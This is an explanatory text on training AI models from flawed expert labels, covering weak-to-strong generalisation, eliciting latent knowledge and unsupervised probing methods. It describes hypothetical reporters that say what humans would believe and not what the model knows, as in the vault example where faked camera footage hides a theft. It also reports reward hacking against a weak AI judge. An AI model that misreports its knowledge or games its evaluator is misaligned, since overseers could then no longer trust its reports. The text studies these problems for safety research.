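A trusted sample takes time and money to collect, and for some questions nobody can supply one. Large pretrained models are another possible source of the missing information. Before such a model is given any expert's labels, it has trained on a vast amount of text or images, and it may already have learned to tell good code from bad or ill patients from healthy ones. If so, the labels only need to indicate which of the many things it has learned is wanted, and flawed labels might be enough for that. In the example of two worlds with the same records, pretraining would be the extra data that tells the worlds apart.

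If a stronger student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation.

### A small model in place of the expert

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human expert. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small model on true answers. This is the supervisor.
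2. Use the supervisor to label new cases, mistakes included.
3. Train a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the true answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on true answers. In one of the experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between them, a PGR of 42%.

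The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the student took up to ten million times as much computation as pretraining the supervisor.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
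| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though they were trained only to fit the supervisors' labels. But the results were worst for predicting preferences, the task closest to how companies steer chatbots. Burns and colleagues also treated the human raters' choices as the truth for that task, so any mistake the raters shared would count as a correct answer.

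They got much better results on the language benchmarks by changing the training target so that the student could disagree with its supervisor. The new target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,H + \alpha\,\hat S,$$

where $H$ is the supervisor's label and $\hat S$ is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives a patient a 5% chance of being ill but the student's prediction rounds to "ill", the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75$, or about 0.76. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

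This method, called the confidence loss, makes the student more confident in its existing predictions, so it would also reinforce a mistake learned in pretraining. It also requires a rough estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of the cases count as positive, which suited their balanced benchmarks. For other data, they suggest estimating the share of positive cases from the supervisor's predictions. If the experts miss a whole kind of patient, that estimate would be too low.

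### Mistakes that are easy to copy

With unlimited data, a flexible student that fits its supervisor's labels imitates the supervisor perfectly, so its PGR is zero. The students in these experiments avoided this partly because they trained on limited data for a short time. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the true answers.

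Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. A small model makes odd mistakes that a large model has had little reason to learn, whereas models trained on human writing are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong.

Researchers varied how easily a strong student model could copy its weaker supervisor's mistakes. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The trained student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead introduced the same number of mistakes by flipping labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

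In another experiment, every question included a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could then copy the answer just by reading it. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 5%.

A professional blind spot is probably closer to these easy cases than to random noise. For example, the rule that a heart attack without ST elevation can wait is short, and a model could read it in many textbooks.

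### How much a student can gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relation between what a student gains and what it fails to copy. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, and write $H$ for the supervisor's labels, $S$ for the student's predictions and $Y$ for the true values. Then

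$$d(S,Y) \;\le\; d(H,Y) - d(S,H).$$

The last term, called the misfit, measures how far the student is from its supervisor's labels after training. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero and the same error as its supervisor.

The proof is geometric. Of all the functions the student can learn, training picks the one closest to the supervisor. If the truth is one of those functions, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

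In the example of ten thousand patients, the true risk of illness is 1 for the 800 typical ill people and 0.67 for the 300 people with the unusual pattern. Suppose a pretrained model already contains the true risks, and training can only multiply them all by the same number. The number that best fits the experts' labels is 0.78.

| | Experts' average labels | Student that can only rescale its own estimates | Student that can set every risk freely |
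|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ill people | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Unusual pattern | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Total squared error | 122 | 44 | 122 |
| Total squared misfit | – | 78 | 0 |

The restricted student gives people with the unusual pattern a risk of 0.52, just above a cut-off of one half, although the experts dismissed 95% of them. This student can't lower its estimate for the unusual pattern without also lowering it for the typical patients, whom the experts mostly got right. The student that can set every risk freely copies the experts' blind spot exactly.

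The example works because the pretrained model already had the right risks. If it had learned from textbooks that the unusual pattern carries a risk of 0.05, the restricted student would give people with that pattern a risk of about 0.045. To work as hoped, weak-to-strong generalisation therefore needs both a student that already represents the truth and a training method that can't easily fit the supervisor's mistake.

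### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that training uses squared error and that the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels over the whole population. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn include the truth and form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Charikar and colleagues relax the assumptions that the fit is the best possible and that the student can learn the truth exactly. They do this by adding a remainder to the inequality, which shrinks as the number of labels grows and as the student's functions get closer to the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy used to train classifiers.

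Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that modern classifiers usually don't learn from a convex set. They also object that the earlier results leave the remainder largely unspecified, so nobody can tell when it is small enough to guarantee a gain. Their own version drops the assumptions about convexity and about the truth being learnable. It holds on average over repeated runs of the whole procedure, and for squared error the remainder is

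$$2\sqrt{E(S-Y)^2}\;\sqrt{E(S-\bar H)^2}.$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced the same student. These supervisors may differ, for instance, because they trained on different samples. If the student matches $\bar H$, the remainder is zero and the student's gain equals the misfit, which measures how much individual supervisors vary around their average.

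This responds to the objections, but it gives little reason to worry less about blind spots. A student that matches the average supervisor keeps the supervisors' shared mistakes, as the average of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did.

Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student inherits its supervisor's error one for one in everything it learns, and that the supervisor's blind spots limit how good the student can get. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations of students' gains assume that the student is more capable than its supervisor, or that regularisation or early stopping keeps the student from fully fitting the labels.

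### Which mistakes the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which mistakes get through for students that are linear in their labels. In the simplest case, such a student keeps the part of the labels that it can represent and drops the rest. Its gain over its supervisor is then

$$\|e_\perp\|^2 - \|f_\perp\|^2,$$

where $e_\perp$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, and $f_\perp$ is the part of the truth that it can't represent.

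A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will perform. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when the student can't represent the largest part of the supervisors' errors, and 6 when it can.

We can't settle the matter from the misfit either, unless we know that the student can represent the truth. In another of their examples, the student drops a component of the supervisor's labels, and the misfit is 1. The example has two versions that differ only in the truth, like the two worlds with the same records. In the first, the component is correct, and dropping it raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the second, the truth contains the exact opposite of that component, and dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25.

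Li and Cai prove that the number of true answers needed to choose well among several supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, which is at most the number of supervisors minus one. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. This helps anyone who can collect only a few true answers, but the proofs cover only linear students. Even a good choice of supervisor can't remove a mistake that all the supervisors make and the student can represent.

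A student may do better if the sign that experts overlook often appears together with one they recognise. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a simple model of images in which each image contains an easy feature, a hard feature or both. A dog's face might be easy to recognise and its tail hard. The supervisor can use only the easy feature, but it correctly labels most images that contain both. The student can learn the hard feature from those images and then recognise it in images that lack the easy one. With plenty of data, the student's error falls almost to zero early in training, but in experiments it rose back nearly to the supervisor's level when training continued too long.

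Something similar could happen with ECGs, if some patients with ST elevation also show a subtler sign of a blocked artery. But in the model of Oh and colleagues, the supervisor guesses on images that contain only the hard feature, and is right half the time. Cardiologists would instead call nearly all patients with only the subtler sign healthy, so a student would train on many labels that consistently favor ignoring the sign.

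### Supervisors with a systematic bias

Several studies have tested students whose supervisors make more systematic errors. The errors all came from small models or artificial rules, not from human experts who share a blind spot. The closest evidence from real human errors is the earlier work on psychologists' ratings and chess players' games, where the models gained mostly by removing errors that varied from person to person or from one judgement to the next.

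Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used images with misleading backgrounds. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can classify most birds correctly from the background alone. Birds on the less common background, the minority group, make up 5% of the original training data. They paired supervisors and students from five pretrained image models, trained only the final layer of each, and varied the share of minority images separately for the supervisor and the student. They did the same with three other datasets.

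When the supervisor had trained on the original, biased data, students outperformed it most if their own images were equally biased. The gain shrank as the students' images became more balanced. This is surprising, since balanced data normally help. A likely reason is that a supervisor that relies on the background mislabels many minority images, so adding more of these images adds more wrong labels of the same kind.

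Their theory, which covers linear regression, gives a similar result. With enough labels, the student always beats its supervisor if the two minority shares are equal, but the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between them. If the minority share is 40% for the supervisor and 10% for the student, the student can do worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time, using only the images it is most confident about and a loss that penalises it less for confidently disagreeing with the labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird images, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by a relative 21%. When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, the method worked partly by leaving out minority images. This protects the student from wrong labels, but the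 student still has to work out the right answers for those images from its pretraining and the other images.

### Supervisors outside their experience

An expert can also be unreliable because the cases are unfamiliar, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new kind of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

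They then developed a method, RAVEN, that trains the student on several supervisors at once and learns how much weight to give each. It starts with the cases on which all the supervisors agree, then alternates between fitting the student to the weighted labels and adjusting the weights to suit the student's predictions. The table gives accuracy on three sets of images from unfamiliar places or times. RAVEN used three supervisors in these tests.

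| Images | Supervisor | Plain training | RAVEN | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumour tissue, new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, later years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without using any true answers. Even so, the students recovered only about a sixth of the gap on average. On US medical exam questions, with supervisors trained on Indian ones, the largest student scored 27.7% with RAVEN, 27.6% with plain training, and 36.4% when trained on true answers.

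The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture how human annotators differ. RAVEN also did well when the supervisors had different designs or were trained on different data. A blind spot shared by all the supervisors would be a harder test, because they would agree on those cases and RAVEN would treat them as easy and start with them.

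### Withholding doubtful labels

Burns and colleagues tried to filter out harmful labels by keeping only those the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. Filtering by confidence would also fail on a blind spot, where the experts are confident and wrong.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, decide which labels to replace based on whether the student is likely to answer correctly, rather than on the supervisor's confidence. They first train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using other datasets with known answers. When the predicted chance is above 80%, the student's answer replaces the supervisor's label. Otherwise, the method keeps the supervisor's label but adjusts it slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

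They tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter model as the student. The three benchmarks cover science, yes-or-no questions about a text, and everyday reasoning.

| Accuracy | Science | Yes-or-no | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Plain training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
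| Withholding labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Trained on true answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The method did best on all three, though it recovered only 15% of the gap on the yes-or-no questions. On those questions, the confidence loss, which strengthens a student's beliefs without checking them, made the student less accurate than its supervisor.

Lang and colleagues found that the student's ability to judge its own knowledge carried over from one kind of question to another. To help with a blind spot the experts share, this ability would have to carry over from questions with reliable answers to the questions the experts get wrong. If the answers used to train it came from the same profession as the experts, the student would learn to count the profession's mistakes as knowledge.

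*Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the problem as learning when to trust the supervisor. It warns that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student's training when the cases differ from those the supervisor knows.

### Describing the evaluator to the student

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback but add to each training example a description of the evaluator whose standards the example reflects. Once the model is in use, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and then work out what the better one would want.

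The first experiment used political writing. Harris and colleagues generated articles with a strong or moderate slant, either progressive or conservative, and trained three versions of a model with 8 billion parameters on them. One was trained with a correct description of each article's slant, one with no description, and one with randomly assigned descriptions. They then told each version that the evaluator was unbiased and asked it to write from opposite sides of the same topics.

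The results were even-handed 64.8% of the time with correct descriptions, compared with 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with random ones. The original model, which had never trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the method only partly reversed the effect of that training. An AI model graded the results, and a closely related model had written the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

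In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and a reward of $s$ for accepting it. The value of $s$ varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and was given in the description. In the final test, the description gave $s$ as zero. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Six of the nine training runs worked well and three failed.

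Both experiments posed an easier problem than correcting a blind spot. The slanted articles leaned in both directions, so the unbiased evaluator lay between examples that the model had seen. In the addition task, honesty earned more reward than agreement whenever $s$ was below 1, so part of the training favored the right answer. With a blind spot, the experts all err in the same direction, and they can't describe the mistake because no one has noticed it.

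A developer could still describe how the labels were made. The training examples might state that a cardiologist had read the ECG, and after training the developer could ask the model for the result an angiogram would give. Harris and colleagues did not test anything like this. The method could work only if the model already had some idea of how a cardiologist's reading differs from an angiogram result.

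## Whether a model reports what it knows or what an expert would say

When a developer asks a model what an angiogram would show, the model may give its own best estimate, or it may predict what a cardiologist would say. These answers are the same on every case that cardiologists get right, so the developer can't tell from a good score on those cases which one the model is giving.

Latent knowledge is information that a model has learned and uses but doesn't report. Here, "knows" means only that part of the model's computation tracks a fact and helps it predict correctly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer.

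### The guarded diamond

In a thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate. The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and the system searches for actions that earn a good judgement.

The search might find actions that let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must represent somewhere in its computation that the camera would be showing a picture. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that information.

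The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. People label cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and the developer trains the reporter on those labels. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator finds the part of the computation that represents where the diamond is and puts it into words.
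- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly, and they differ only where the human judge is wrong. For example, when a thief fakes the camera footage, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

If the experts' mistakes get into the training labels, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does. In the example of ten thousand patients, a translator would give the 300 people with the unusual pattern their true risk of 0.67, while a simulator would give them the experts' 0.05. Over all the patients, the translator's total squared loss on the experts' labels would be 122 higher, so training would favour the simulator. If the developer left out everyone with the pattern and corrected the remaining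 labels, both reporters would fit equally well. The model's answer for the unusual pattern would then depend on which reporter training found. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no mistakes, because the problem is hard even then.

### Three fixes and their counterexamples

They test each proposed fix by looking for any conceivable predictor that would defeat it.

One fix is to give the judges AI assistants, so that they can correctly label cases that would otherwise fool them. A model that simulates an unassisted person would then get those cases wrong in training, but one that simulates the assisted judge would get them right and still fail wherever that judge is wrong. To prevent those remaining failures, the assistants would have to teach people everything the predictor had learned, which could take far more compute than training the predictor. For example,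 a network that can explain why a protein folds in a certain way may take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold.

Another fix is to penalise complexity, which could favour the translator because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's computation, while the simulator has to model how a person reasons. But the translator must grow as the predictor's way of representing the world moves further from ours, and the simulator's size depends only on the person. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, even "there is a diamond on the pedestal" could need a very long definition. For a narrow professional judgement, the simulator might be simpler from the start, because the rule it has to reproduce can be short, as the ST-elevation rule is.

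A subtler fix penalises reporters that depend on late steps in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rest of the video, because the picture in front of the camera might later tear and reveal the theft. This fix fails if a careful thief tampers with the camera first and steals only if nobody will ever notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter could save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it had established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

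These counterexamples show that each fix could fail, but experiments are needed to learn whether it would fail on an ordinary neural network. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every conceivable case at perhaps 50%.

### Searching for answers that are consistent

A year before the OpenAI experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels:

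1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for each version. Subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the last word itself matters less.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. The probe minimises
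$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The minimum is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of zero, so including this term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every answer.

Burns and colleagues tried this with six language models on ten datasets. Leaving out a model that had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true answers. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model did not get worse. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, which weakens this evidence. The unusual prompt may have confused the model without leading it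 to imitate false answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula is not specific to truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, with $h = 1$ for yes and $h = 0$ for no. A probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero, which is a perfect score. The probe that training finds therefore depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

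In a test with film reviews and a 70-billion-parameter model, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt left contrast-consistent search (CCS) no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of its probes had learned to detect the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

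In another of their experiments, Alice has something like a blind spot. She sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabels texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt shows some of her answers and then presents a new text. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points. Almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. A developer who checked those probes only on other topics would have missed the problem. Two simpler clustering methods mostly gave the correct topic here, so the failure was not inevitable.

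Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness. A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what different groups believe, and a group's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Cardiologists' opinions would pass the CCS test, since a cardiologist who calls an artery open also denies that it is blocked. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to remove distracting features. This could help remove the effect of a stray word, but an expert's opinion would be harder to remove because it matches the truth in most cases.

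### Models trained to make systematic mistakes

Probes do better when their training includes some correct answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight language models and 12 datasets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model says yes if the city is east of Greenwich.

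They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. They scored each probe by AUC. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87, and they measured how much of that gap each probe recovered.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
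|---|---|---|
| Best probe trained on correct answers | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All, including Bob's | 15% |

CCS is attractive mainly because it can train on questions nobody can answer, but including them made it perform much worse. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output.

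This is good evidence that a model can contain the right answer while giving a wrong one. However, the training had taught every model both Alice's answers, which were correct, and Bob's. When all the experts in a field make the same mistakes, nobody supplies correct labels for those cases.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learns what the activations look like on Alice's easy questions and flags any that look unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The detector might not work on a human simulator, because a simulator produces its right and wrong answers in the same way, so its activations may look normal even when it is wrong.

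### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer who can buy correct labels has to decide how many to buy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced a correct label at \$1 and a cheap one, produced by a small language model, at \$0.10. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The table shows averages over three tasks.

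| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, buying only correct ones worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At \$257, the best mixture spent about half the money on cheap labels, which made up nine in ten of the labels bought. Stronger models seem to need fewer labels. On a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, needed only ten correct examples to reach 92%.

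A blind spot shared by the cheap labellers would make their labels less useful, and it could also undermine one of the methods that Mallen and Belrose tested. That method trains a model on cheap labels, then buys correct labels for the cases where the model is least certain. At a cost of \$257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. But in the example of ten thousand patients, a model trained on the experts' labels gives typical ill people a risk of 0.90 and people with the unusual pattern a risk of 0.05. Because 0.90 is closer to 0.5, the model is less certain about the typical cases, so the method would buy correct labels for all 800 of them before buying any for the unusual ones.

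### Training a model on its own consistent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use no outside labels at all. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $y_i$ for the cases $x_i$ that maximises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

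where $P$ is the pretrained model's own probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it can if they all follow one concept it has learned. The penalty for contradictions discourages such solutions as calling every answer true.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a case, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

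| Task | ICM | CCS | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | – | 80.5% |

The supplied labels were the reference answers, except for the question about replies, where a single human annotator gave each label. The test answers for that question came from a vote of four people, who may have shared some mistakes. The bloggers had stated their own gender, which human annotators identified correctly only 60% of the time. ICM therefore recovered an ability that those annotators lacked.

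Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

The result on common misconceptions seems the most relevant to blind spots, because the model had to reject things that many people believe. But experts have already corrected most popular misconceptions in writing, and a language model has probably been trained on those corrections. If a whole profession shares a mistake, the training data may contain few corrections of it.

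The researchers also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They had the model compare pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", but its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun. A medical model could fail in the same way. It might hold information about which arteries are blocked, yet most readily connect the words "blocked artery" with the cardiologists' rule.

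*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. If the profession's rule has a shorter description than the truth, a search for coherence will favour the rule.

### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy. They tested CCS, a relative of ICM that uses less compute, probes trained on easy questions, and several combinations of these methods. Each test added a difficulty that real tasks are likely to have.

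They began with features more prominent than the truth. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. They also asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched a statement's political leaning better than its factual accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

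Rare cases were also difficult. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. Only one method had an AUC above 0.75, a probe trained instead only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

The methods were also overconfident. They scored maths solutions and political value judgements with similar confidence when given a mixture of both, even though the value judgements have no agreed answer. So a hospital could not rely on low confidence to identify the questions a model can't answer.

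Combining methods helped in some tests, but no method did well in all of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people will use these methods where they have no true answers to check against. The tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which are far weaker than today's best, and did not include fine-tuning. Stronger models may represent the truth more prominently, but they may also represent experts' opinions more accurately.

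*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which an outside observer has to decode. But it learns from examples, so it could learn to say what its trainers expect.

### The model must already represent the truth

Like weak-to-strong generalisation, these methods depend on what the model has already learned. Burns and colleagues say CCS works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so when it reads the statement. If a model has learned about the unusual pattern only from doctors who dismiss it, even a perfect direct translator would repeat their mistake. Honest reporting corrects a blind spot only if the model has learned more than the experts, for example from patients' outcomes or from a minority of doctors who recognise the pattern.

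Researchers could test this with a trusted sample, by training a probe on the model's activations for patients who have had angiograms and then checking it on other patients with blockages that cardiologists miss. If the probe does no better than the cardiologists, the model probably lacks the information or holds it in a form that the probe can't read. If the probe does better, it may have learned how to detect these blockages from the sample instead of using what the model already knew. When a few dozen or a few hundred examples improve a model's answers to unrelated questions, Mallen and Belrose take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. A stronger test would therefore be to train the probe on angiogram results for patients with some ECG patterns and see whether it also detects blockages in patients with different ones.

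## Supervising work that experts misjudge

A hospital that doubts its cardiologists' reading of an ECG can check it with an angiogram. A developer whose AI agents write software, prove theorems or carry out research also needs to know whether the work is right. Once the agents are better at the work than the people who review it, how well the developer can tell depends largely on whether there is a way to check the results without relying on the reviewers' judgement.

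### Work with a checkable result and work without one

The clearest case is a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, whether or not any mathematician understands the argument. The result is an outcome label, so developers can train a model on it without passing on anyone's mistakes. People still have to judge whether the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

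Now suppose the developer asks an agent whether the next model will be safe to release. If the agent is wrong, the developer may find out only after the release, too late to correct the agent's training. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. The difficult ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. In the terms used earlier for doctors, the reviewers have a blind spot and there are no outcome labels to correct it.

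AI has improved much faster on tasks that are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this gap in performance a "growing chasm". When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The rejections are evidence of what agents could do in 2026, but in this case the reviewers noticed that something was wrong. A flawed paper is more dangerous when reviewers accept it because they would have made the same mistake, and a test scored by those reviewers would count it as a success.

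In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained the same model on the same competition-style maths problems in two ways. When a program checked each final answer against the correct one, accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%. When a weaker AI model judged the solutions instead, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising, so a developer without the correct answers would not have seen the decline.

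### An argument about automated safety research

Some AI developers plan to hand much of their safety research to AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead a developer to mistake a dangerous model for a safe one and release it, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

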